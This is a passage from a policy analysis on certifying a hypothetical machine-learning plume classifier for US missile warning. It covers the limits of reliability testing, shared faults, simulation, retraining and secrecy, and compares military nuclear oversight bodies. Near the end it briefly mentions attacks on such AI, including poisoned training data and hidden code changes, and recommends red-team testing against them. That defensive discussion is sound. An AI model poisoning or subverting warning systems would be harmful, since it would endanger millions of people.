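Suppose, for illustration, that real attacks come once every 1,000 years and false alarms once every ten years. Over 1,000 years, a system that missed nothing would report one real attack and about 100 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real. Detecting missiles more reliably would not improve that proportion. Cutting false alarms to one per 1,000 years would raise it to one in two, so a certifier would have good reason to want that rate even though it takes 3,000 years to demonstrate.

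The true frequency of attack is unknown and surely varies. If a crisis raised the risk to a rate of one attack in ten years, half of all alarms would be real even at the original false alarm rate. A certifier can therefore vouch for the system's error rates but not for the probability that a particular alarm is real.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic argument about the limits of testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, failures would be about ten billion hours apart on average. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

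Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers removed faults from a program one at a time. To reach the target, the researchers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for ten years without failing, should give it only an even chance of running another ten without a failure. They also analysed test data from a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold.

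Missile warning requires less extreme reliability than flight control. A limit of one false alarm per thousand years is about one per 8.8 million hours, just short of the one per 10 million at which Butler and Finelli's "ultrareliable" range begins. A limit of one per ten years is a hundred times less strict. Assessors have also set testable targets for other critical software. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the system meets this target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests.

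What an assessor can show about a system's reliability depends on the system and the available evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objecting to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence research laboratory, held in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in some useful cases, though probably not in all. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which considers machine learning in self-driving cars, finds that operational testing can support claims of moderate reliability but cannot establish ultra-high reliability by itself.

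A certifier might therefore use operating experience to show that the plume classifier raises fewer than one false alarm per ten years, but would need other evidence to support a rate below one per thousand years.

### Redundant sensors

A second sensor can make false alarms much rarer. Suppose the satellites give a false alarm once in ten years, and the radars wrongly confirm one in a thousand of these. If the errors are independent, both systems report the same false attack only once in 10,000 years. But a shared fault that triggered false reports from both once a century would make joint false alarms about a hundred times more frequent.

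Separate pieces of software often share faults. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same ones. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, also consider software components particularly prone to such joint failures.

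Testers would struggle to find a fault that makes two versions of a program fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, such joint failures happen a thousand times more often than the designers assume, yet a 100-year test would probably not reveal the problem.

Infrared sensors and radars work by different physical means, so they have a better claim to independence than two programs reading the same data or two satellites running the same classifier. That claim would weaken if one learned component combined the satellite and radar data. Saltini and colleagues expect the military to use AI for this, to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. A certifier would have to identify all the software, training data and communications equipment that the satellites and radars share.

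Redundancy also involves a tradeoff between missed launches and false alarms. If two sources each independently miss 1 launch in 1,000, a system that requires both to agree before any alert will miss about 2 in 1,000. If either source can trigger an alert, the system will very rarely miss a launch, but the false alarms of both sources add up.

### Replay and simulation

The U.S. Space Force says that SBIRS sensors send raw infrared data to the ground as well as the events the satellites detect themselves. If the service has kept the raw data, testers could run years of it through the classifier in a much shorter time. The first SBIRS sensor reached orbit in 2006, so the archive would cover about 20 years at most. Testers would have to exclude any year the developer used for training, because the classifier has already learned from it. Running more copies of the classifier would not add years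 of evidence, because every copy would process the same data, including the same instances of sun glint.

In their argument, Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process each one quickly. By their calculation, testing for a one-in-a-billion failure rate takes more than a million years if the system receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days if it receives one a month and each test lasts a tenth of a second. The plume classifier resembles both kinds of system. Attacks are rare, so testers can simulate thousands of them in an afternoon. But the classifier also receives infrared data continuously, and a false alarm could arise in that data at any time.

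Simulation is unavoidable because nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they warned that confidence in the results would then depend on the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct. If the simulator draws a new missile's plume incorrectly, even a million successful runs won't reveal the error. If the certifier sees a 10 percent chance that the simulator is wrong in some way that matters, the simulated runs alone can't justify much more than 90 percent confidence in the classifier. The evidence is even weaker if the developer trained the classifier on images from the same simulator.

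A certifier could check the simulator by using it to predict how an upcoming missile test will look, then comparing the prediction with the recording. Simulations of salvos, jamming and unfamiliar foreign missiles would still be partly guesswork.

### Analysis of the design

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini point out that such a proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. The plume classifier has a more basic problem, because nobody can specify exactly which patterns of pixels are missile plumes.

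Proofs would be more useful for the ordinary software around the classifier. Engineers might prove that this software stores every discarded detection, that it forwards everything if the classifier stops responding, and that the classifier cannot block radar data. These proofs would not establish the classifier's error rates, but they could help limit the harm its errors do.

A developer might also cite its record with earlier products, but Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record can add little confidence. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 percent. Combining that record with good test results justifies more confidence than either alone, but not much more.

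### Retraining and new satellites

All these counts apply to one version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair to ordinary software may introduce a fault worse than the old one. Retraining can change a classifier's response to every input, so the certifier might then have to restart the 30 years or the 2,995 launches.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a method for keeping part of the evidence gathered before operating conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, and the paper leaves software changes to future work, so the method does not yet cover a retrained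 classifier.

A missile warning system may never stay the same long enough to gather the evidence a certifier would need. Peck reports that the Pentagon wants AI tools that keep their models of threats current, which implies frequent updates. The satellites change too. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares to field a new warning system. GAO reported in 2026 that the planned satellites in low orbit will need replacing about every five years. A classifier that needs 30 years of evidence would use several generations of sensors in that time.

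A more practical approach would be to run the old and new versions on the same live data and investigate every disagreement. This shows what the update changed, but it can't catch a mistake that both versions make.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that any claim of reliability include a list of the changes that would trigger a new assessment. For the classifier, the list should include retraining, a new alarm threshold, a new type of satellite and any change in how the software prepares images. The developer shouldn't write the list, because each item may delay the programme by months.

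### Which decisions the developer should not make

The developer can run many of the tests itself, as the companies did for the NRC at Limerick. But it should not choose the test scenarios, because it tends to think of the situations it designed for, and an enemy would look for ones it overlooked. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a procedure for deciding when an AI system is safe to release, but it assumes that the mix of inputs in service stays fixed. An attacker can change that mix, for instance by launching when sun glint is worst.

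The certifier therefore needs people who try to defeat the classifier. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a team that can make 90 percent of unsafe systems fail, but only 10 percent of safe ones. If this team tries to make a system fail and cannot, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe system failed one ordinary test question in 1,000 and a safe one failed one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 correct answers to provide as much evidence. To claim such a success rate, the team would first have to try its methods on classifiers with known weaknesses.

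Someone other than the developer must also keep the final test data sealed. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, each just bad enough that it should fail, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 percent. Detailed feedback after each failure would raise that chance, because the developer could adjust the next version to suit the test. The certifier should limit the number of attempts and use fresh data for each.

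The certifier should also decide whether the simulator is realistic enough for its results to count as evidence, even if the people who built it work for the developer.

The alarm threshold is the score above which the software treats a detection as a plume. Lowering it reduces missed detections and increases false alarms. A developer could pass a false-alarm test with a high threshold and a missed-detection test with a low one, so the certifier must fix a single setting for both tests. That setting reflects a judgement about how much of each risk the country should accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats the acceptable failure rate as a normative decision, like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini similarly regard accepting a weaker requirement as a social and political choice. A certifier can check whether the software stays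 within the limits, but elected leaders or officials who answer to them should set those limits.

Without adequate incident records, no one would learn that the certificate was a mistake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record a failure without showing whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. It finds that even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The plume classifier's missed launches are harder to record than its false alarms. To find them, the certifier would need the raw data and would have to compare the discarded detections with radar tracks and later intelligence.

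A separate team inside the Defense Department could choose the scenarios, guard the sealed data and judge the simulator, provided it had the protections the Air Force gives its NSCCA teams. There is a stronger case for having someone outside the department decide on the threshold, the definition of a change and the incident records. Strict decisions on these would delay the department's programmes or expose its mistakes, so a team that answers to the Secretary of Defense would have a conflict of interest.

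## Whether secrecy rules out an independent certifier

The Secretary of Defense's conflict of interest might be tolerable if nobody outside the department could certify the software. Defenders of self-certification can argue that nobody could, citing secrecy among other reasons.

### The case for self-certification

A certifier's file on the hypothetical plume classifier would list the things the software mistakes for missiles, the missiles it overlooks and the conditions in which it does worst. An enemy who obtained the file could time a launch for those conditions, or fake an attack. With a copy of the classifier, enemy engineers could simulate thousands of small changes to a rocket's plume until they found one that the classifier discards. Every additional person who reads the file makes a leak more likely.

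The Pentagon has applied similar reasoning to weapons testing in general. On 30 July 2026 the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic testing of weapons, removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's concern that foreign adversaries could use AI to turn such reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

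Few outsiders have both the clearance and the skill to judge the classifier. A certifier would need to understand infrared sensors, machine learning, foreign missiles and how a warning crew works. Most people who know all this probably work for the department, its contractors or the national laboratories. An outside body would have to hire these people or rely on their explanations, as the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS.

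Another argument against an independent certifier is that the president commands the armed forces and answers to voters. A board that could keep warning software out of service would partly decide how well the president can see an attack coming. If an enemy fielded a missile that the current software didn't recognise, and engineers had a fix ready that evening, few people would want the president to wait for the board to meet.

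Delay is a drawback even without an emergency, because the old system stays in service while the certifier examines the new one. The NRC's review of Limerick took more than three years. NORAD was still using its unsuitable computers in 1985 even though it needed no outside regulator's permission to replace them, so requiring another approval might have delayed their replacement further.

Finally, the operator has more to lose than any regulator. The best evidence for this argument comes from Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy that designs, buys and maintains the reactors in American warships and also regulates their safety. The Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) reports more than 7,600 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the same arithmetic as for false alarms, that record puts the accident rate below one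 in about 2,500 reactor-years, with 95 percent confidence. The crew lives beside the reactor and depends on it for air, water and heat. The office's director serves for eight years, long enough to face the results of early decisions.

### What a cleared outsider can see

The government can hide the classifier's weaknesses from the public and still show them to a reviewer who has a clearance and would face prosecution for leaking them. Congress relied on this distinction in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the plants and laboratories where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) reports that the government shielded these sites from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximise production, and that workers, neighbours and the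 environment suffered serious harm.

DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) sets out the Safety Board's powers. The president appoints its five members, all civilian experts, with the Senate's consent. None may work for the Department of Energy or have a significant financial relationship with it or its contractors. The Board can hire up to 130 staff and can station inspectors at the sites. The Secretary of Energy must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and information, including classified information. The Secretary may deny information only to someone who lacks a clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties.

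When the Board finds a problem, it sends the Secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments. It then publishes the final version, unless the contents are classified, and the Secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board can repeat or revise the recommendation. The Secretary then makes a final decision, publishes the reasons and reports them to Congress. The Board is a reviewer rather than a certifier because it cannot compel the Secretary to do anything except answer and report, and its reviews may not delay construction of a new facility.

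Requiring the department to respond can still have some effect. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation about the tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, but the Board then required yearly reports on safety upgrades there. In October 2025, the Board sent the department the results of an investigation at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers had complained about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly. It listed 19 possible improvements and posted a public version of its report online. The law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the Board's oversight but entitles it to any weapons information it needs for its other work.

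Congress drew the same distinction for weapons testing. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) about DOT&E's reports quotes the law requiring the director to submit an unclassified version alongside any classified one. POGO, a watchdog group, argues that removing the annual reports from public view appears to break federal law. It also found that many were still available on the same website to anyone who knew their addresses, which makes the removal a weak security measure.

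The disclosure argument is stronger for warning software than for most weapons. Even an unexplained refusal to certify the classifier could reveal to an enemy that the current software has a gap the Pentagon was trying to close. A certifier might therefore have to keep some verdicts secret and explain them only to the president and a few members of Congress. The certification would still be independent, but the public would have to trust the certifier without seeing its reasons.

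### The Safety Board in 2025 and 2026

The Board lost its quorum of three in early 2025. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) found two of the five seats filled that August. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that the acting chairman left in October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Her term ends in October 2027. The law lets a chairperson carry on some of the Board's work for up to a year without a quorum. The Spokesman-Review reported that after that year the Board could offer little more than nonbinding advice. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House still hadn't nominated enough members by the autumn of 2026.

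Access broke down soon afterwards. When Summers (2025) wrote to Congress in July 2025, the Board had no denials to report. In April 2026 Lee (2026) asked the Secretary of Energy to meet outstanding requests or formally deny them, and got no reply. In July DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. The Board had been unable to review the electrical testers that workers at Pantex rely on to keep stray electricity away from nuclear explosives.

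By the Board's account, officials did not cite a missing clearance as the reason for any of the eight refusals. They described some documents as "pre-decisional" or intended for internal use, and some meetings as closed to outsiders. They considered other material beyond the Board's remit. This last reason may have some merit, because the Board oversees only defense nuclear facilities and some of the meetings dealt largely with other buildings. But a schedule of experiments with nuclear materials, which the Board's staff had received until February 2025, seems well within its remit.

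The dispute continued in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the Board's difficulties at the Nevada test site. The Board has also stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it works with the department to check them for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

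Meanwhile the department is changing the rules that the Board monitors. In August 2026, under an initiative called Project Velocity, it revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four more. It says the changes replace attention to procedure with accountability for results. In November members of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general to find out who had proposed the changes and whether contractors had drafted any of them. The department can change these rules because the statute treats the Secretary as both operator and regulator of the sites.

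The Board worked with classified material for more than three decades, and it says the department cooperated fully for most of that time. Its troubles now come from vacancies and an uncooperative department. It can issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them, but it would be unusual for one part of the executive branch to sue another, and a board with one member is in a weak position to try. Filling the vacancies would not guarantee an effective board. GAO notes that earlier assessments blamed a decline in the Board's effectiveness largely on bad relations among its members.

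### Finding people with clearance and skill

Naval Reactors is the office with the best record of self-regulation, and even it sees some value in outside review. It sends new reactor designs to the NRC's staff and to the ACRS, the NRC's panel of outside experts, which can meet in closed session to discuss classified details. According to the American Nuclear Society, the panel has up to 15 members from industry, universities, national laboratories and government. Military reactors don't need an NRC licence, so the reviewers only give advice, and Naval Reactors decides whether to follow it. The reviews are mostly secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how often they change a design.

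The practice goes back to the Atomic Energy Commission, and it worked less well for the Army and Air Force than for the Navy. In its *Review of "Section 91.b." Reactors* (1966), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that divided responsibility was hindering safety reviews. The committee was satisfied with the Navy's arrangements. But the Commission lost control of Army and Air Force reactors once the Defense Department began operating them, and its regulatory staff didn't routinely receive reports on how they were running. The committee considered the Pentagon's own safety groups essentially "in-house". It wanted the Commission to have clear responsibility for reviewing military reactors throughout their lives, "except where military considerations are controlling".

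That exception would probably cover most of missile warning. The complaint about operating reports applies more directly to the plume classifier. A certifier who saw the classifier before it entered service, but never saw the detections it later discarded, would have much the same problem as the Commission's staff.

The NRC has stronger powers over the factories that make the Navy's reactor fuel. One of them, Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, processes highly enriched uranium under an NRC licence. In March 2006 about 35 litres of uranium solution leaked there, and under slightly different conditions it could have started a chain reaction. The NRC's inspectors knew about the leak, but the public didn't find out until 2007, because the NRC withheld most documents about the plant under a policy it had worked out with Naval Reactors. After another series of problems, the company suspended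 most production at the end of 2009 and needed the NRC's agreement to restart.

In this case the NRC, a civilian regulator outside the Defense Department, had access to secret work and could hold up supplies for the Navy. But it was judging industrial safety at a private company, and its inspectors did not have to decide whether the fuel would perform well in a submarine. The case also shows that when only the regulator knows what happened, the public may find out late. The NRC changed its policy after members of Congress objected.

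Qualified people are scarce. Some of the Safety Board's members and staff came from Naval Reactors, which suggests how small the pool is. It would be even smaller for missile warning software built with machine learning. But the department's internal reviewers need the same skills and clearances, so the shortage is hardly an argument for leaving the work to them. The department has also made the shortage worse. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts at DOT&E that removed about 74 percent of its staff, by Defense News's count. POGO puts the loss at more than half, and reports that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 251 to 152. GAO has asked whether the office needs more secure workspace to oversee classified programmes. The department could buy that space fairly quickly, but training and clearing specialists takes years.

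### The president's authority

Two American arrangements bring technical judgements to the president without letting the experts decide. The older one, which President Clinton began in 1995, concerns the nuclear stockpile. A law now codified at 50 U.S.C. 2525 requires the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories and the commander of STRATCOM to assess every year whether the weapons are safe, reliable and able to perform as intended. The directors must also say whether any problem calls for an underground nuclear test. Each laboratory appoints a "red team" of experts to challenge its conclusions.

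The directors send their reports to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, who can add comments but must forward the reports unchanged to the president. The president then sends the reports and comments to Congress. A director can't withdraw a warhead from service. As far as the public summaries show, the assessments have supported maintaining the stockpile without explosive tests.

The laboratories are assessing weapons they designed, which is the arrangement's weakness. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work, which helps, but both belong to the Department of Energy and depend on it for money. The contractors that run the laboratories also employ their directors. The arrangement does more to protect a judgement once it is made than to ensure that the person making it is independent.

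The other arrangement covers spacecraft that carry nuclear material. A presidential memorandum of August 2019 established the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board, with members from NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation, and from the NRC where appropriate. The board examines the safety analysis for more hazardous launches and reports on its quality. It replaced separate panels for each mission, such as the one that reviewed the Cassini probe before it left for Saturn in 1997 with about 33 kilograms of plutonium fuel.

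The memorandum tied the level of approval to the risk. The head of the sponsoring agency could decide on most government launches. A launch needed the president's approval if it had at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident exposing any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation, about five times the yearly limit for American nuclear workers. The review board could not veto any launch, and the sponsoring agency could have a seat on it. Because a memorandum, not a statute, established the board, a president could change or abolish it without asking Congress.

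These precedents partly answer the objection about command authority. A certifier would rule on software before it entered service and would have no part in deciding how to respond to a warning. The president could also keep the right to overrule a refusal. If the rules followed the stockpile law, the president would see the certifier's original judgement before overruling it, and Congress would be informed. The objection is still a good one against a board that could bind the president, but it isn't a reason to give the Secretary of Defense the last word.

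### What the Nimrod crash showed about operators

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. An inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show that its risks were acceptable, should have revealed the danger. BAE Systems wrote the safety case, QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it. When BAE handed over its work as complete, about 40 percent of the hazards were still open and another 30 percent were unclassified.

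The air force and the crew both bore the consequences of a mistake, but that didn't prevent one. The people who approved the safety case didn't fly in the aircraft, and Haddon-Cave found that years of cost-cutting and reorganisation had distracted the ministry from safety. Workers at the American weapons plants were in a similar position during the Cold War. An operator's stake in safety protects people best when those who approve the equipment share the risk and find out quickly when they are wrong.

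Missile warning meets the second condition poorly. A submarine crew sees every day how its reactor behaves, and the Navy learns from about a hundred reactors at once. The plume classifier might go for years without a real attack to detect, and nobody would notice a plume it had discarded unless they looked for it. The officials who approved the classifier would share the risk, since they might well die in a nuclear war that it helped to cause, but so would millions of people who had no say. The officials would also feel the pressure of a late programme every week.

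### Regulators inside defence ministries

Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in response to the Nimrod inquiry, and it began work in April 2010. It writes the rules for military flying, audits the organisations that maintain aircraft, certifies new designs and can suspend its approvals. It is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, whose head answers to the defence secretary rather than to the chiefs of the air force, army or navy. This gives it managerial independence from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. But it belongs to the Ministry of Defence, and its authority comes mainly from a charter that the defence secretary issues, not from an act of Parliament.

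This scrutiny helped delay the British army's Watchkeeper drone but didn't make it reliable. The army had expected to have the drone in service by 2010, but it wasn't released for service until 2014, partly because its makers had trouble supplying the evidence that the new authority wanted. Five Watchkeepers then crashed between 2014 and 2018, so the authority evidently had grounds for caution.

The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, another part of the Defence Safety Authority, covers the submarine reactors and nuclear weapons activities that civil law exempts. Its inspectors have the necessary clearances and can withhold permission for work. In 2012 a test reactor at Vulcan, in the north of Scotland, showed small amounts of radioactivity in its cooling water. The ministry told the regulator and Scotland's environment agency, but kept the problem secret from the public until the defence secretary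 addressed Parliament in March 2014.

For about a decade the ministry published the regulator's annual reports, which repeatedly warned of a shortage of qualified nuclear engineers. In 2017 it stopped publishing them, citing national security. Parliament and the public were then less able to find out whether the ministry was acting on the warnings.

Britain also has a regulator outside the Ministry of Defence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, a civil body with its own statute, licenses the sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield where Britain makes and maintains its warheads. After corrosion appeared in the steel frame of a uranium building at Aldermaston in 2012, the office served a legal notice requiring the operator to deal with it. It can refuse permission for hazardous work even if the ministry wants it done. Its remit is site safety, so warhead design stays with the ministry and the ministry's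 own regulator.

Australia faced the choice between these models when it decided to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Its Naval Nuclear Power Safety Act 2024 created a regulator that can grant, refuse and suspend licences. The regulator's inspectors can order dangerous work to stop. The regulator is separate from the navy and the Department of Defence, but it reports to the defence minister, who can give it directions in limited circumstances involving national security. The regulator has little record so far, because Australia doesn't yet have a nuclear-powered submarine.

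Critics, including the Australian Greens, objected that the minister responsible for delivering the submarines shouldn't also be responsible for their regulator. Some wanted the regulator to answer to the health minister, as the country's civil radiation regulator does. The government replied that the regulator was outside the military chain of command and needed to work closely with defence on highly classified technology. The government was right that the regulator has managerial independence, since no admiral can dictate its findings. But the critics were right that its legal independence is incomplete, because the minister who oversees the programme also influences the regulator's budget and appointments, even without ever issuing a direction.

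### Which objections survive

Every arrangement in the table gives reviewers access to secret material, at least in law. The arrangements differ in which organization the reviewers belong to and whether they can refuse approval.

| Arrangement | What it judges | Outside the operating department? | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Safety of US weapons plants | Yes | No |
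| NRC and ACRS, naval reactors | Safety of reactor designs | Yes | No |
| NRC, naval fuel factories | Safety of private plants | Yes | Yes |
| Annual stockpile assessment | Whether US warheads are safe and would work | No | No |
| Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board | Safety analysis for space launches | Partly; the sponsor may have a seat | No |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Safety of warhead sites | Yes | Yes |
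| UK Military Aviation Authority | Airworthiness | No | Yes |
| UK Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator | Submarine reactors and weapons activities | No | Yes |
| Australian naval nuclear regulator | Submarine reactor safety | Yes, but under the same minister | Yes |

Secrecy therefore doesn't rule out an independent certifier. Two of these bodies are legally independent and have the power to refuse, even at sites with some of their countries' most sensitive nuclear work. Secrecy does limit what the certifier could publish, and publicity is often a reviewer's main source of influence. The Safety Board's recommendations are influential largely because the Secretary has to answer them in public. A certifier that had to keep its refusals secret would have an even greater need for a binding power to refuse.

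The objection about delay is harder to answer. Reactors, factories and aircraft change slowly enough for a regulator to examine each important modification, but engineers might want to retrain a plume classifier several times a year. None of these precedents shows how an outside body could keep up with that pace, and a certifier that fell behind could leave the watch floor with software known to be out of date. A shortage of experts would make the delays worse, at least in the early years.

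There is also no precedent for certifying warning software itself. None of these bodies has had to decide whether a secret system would give a president accurate information about an attack. Nearly all of them deal with accidents that could injure workers, crews or the public. The closest parallel is the stockpile assessment, in which the laboratory directors judge both whether a weapon is safe and whether it would work, but they are assessing their own designs and cannot reject them. The experience of these bodies shows that outsiders can work with nuclear secrets, but an outside certifier would still have to show that it could judge missile-warning software.

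## Oversight models proposed by Congress and analysts

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proposed an outside body with the power to reject nuclear command and control software. Congress and outside analysts have proposed weaker measures, from one-off reviews to permanent testing rules for military AI. Some could considerably improve the checks on the hypothetical plume classifier. But the strictest rules now before Congress apply to weapons, not missile warning, and the proposals that cover missile warning would mostly produce reports and advice.

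### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic independent examination of how nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States began its first in December 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked a five-member commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to examine nuclear command and control. The commission reported in 1992 that better safeguards were possible, but most of its work remains secret. The review is associated with a coded lock on the launch of missiles from submarines, which the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review said the Navy should have in place by 1997.

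In section 1644 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2022, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to arrange another independent review, modelled on Kirkpatrick's, of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the missile warning and attack assessment system. The department said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it had commissioned the work. It does not appear to have published any findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers examined warning software or whether the department changed anything as a result.

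The main strength of these reviews is their breadth. A certifier judges one system against its requirements, while fail-safe reviewers can ask whether the requirements make sense and what happens when several systems fail together. One weakness is that the secretary arranges the reviews and decides what to do about the results. Another is that they are rare, with about 30 years between Kirkpatrick's report and the next review. Reviewers could not keep up with each retrained version of a plume classifier, but they could find out who is allowed to change the alarm threshold and whether anyone looks at the detections the classifier discards.

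The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new generation of fail-safe reviews. Its article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, human judgement stayed central and engineers could test the technology adequately. AI may undermine all three assumptions. The article adds that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand the models.

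Asking every nuclear-armed state to take part makes sense, because a false warning in Russia or China could lead to as many American deaths as one in the United States, and no American certifier could examine the Russian or Chinese software. Each state could review its own systems without revealing its secrets to the others. But each government would decide how independent its review was, and outsiders would have little way to check. No nuclear-armed state appears to have announced an AI-informed review.

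### Studies that include conventional systems

In his 2025 article, Shanahan, the retired general, urges senior military and intelligence leaders to begin detailed studies of AI in nuclear decision-making, with help from experts at technology companies and universities. The studies would extend well beyond NC3 to conventional weapons, sensors, intelligence systems and networks that might indirectly influence a nuclear decision. He worries that officials may not know that AI has shaped what they are being told.

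In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to propose a threat-tracking system. If an officer on the strategic watch sees that system label a launch as hostile just after an alert from the plume classifier, the officer may take the label as confirmation, even though both systems might have used the same infrared data. A certifier who examined only the classifier would miss this problem.

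Shanahan wants the studies to map such influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and to include teams that try to make the systems fail. He also wants leaders to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. If the combined effects look bad enough, he would accept banning some uses. At an event in September 2026, he said that the gravest risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, rather than from giving AI direct authority over weapons (Shanahan, 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*).

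These studies would be hard to finish. Nobody seems to have counted the conventional systems that feed into NC3. Shanahan concedes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames help but are not enough. The studies could therefore find dangerous connections without showing that they had found them all. Even an incomplete map would help a certifier identify the systems that share the classifier's data. The department does not appear to have announced any study on this scale.

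### A risk framework inside the department

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes a more detailed plan. Five bodies would write a standard method for assessing the risks of using AI in NC3 and in maintaining the nuclear stockpile. Four are in the Defense Department: STRATCOM, the research agency DARPA, and the offices for defence policy and nuclear deterrence. The fifth is the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would then apply the method.

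The framework would cover three kinds of risk. The first is confabulation, in which a generative model confidently presents false content. This matters more for a chatbot that summarises intelligence than for a classifier that sorts infrared detections, but the memo's advice to test on data from the intended use, which may be highly sensitive, applies to both. The second is that people defer too readily to the machine. The memo recommends testing AI systems with real operators in conditions close to actual use, for example when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. That would be a good test of whether a warning crew can recognise a false plume. The third is attack, including poisoned training data and hidden changes to code, for which the memo recommends simulated attacks on both the system and its operators.

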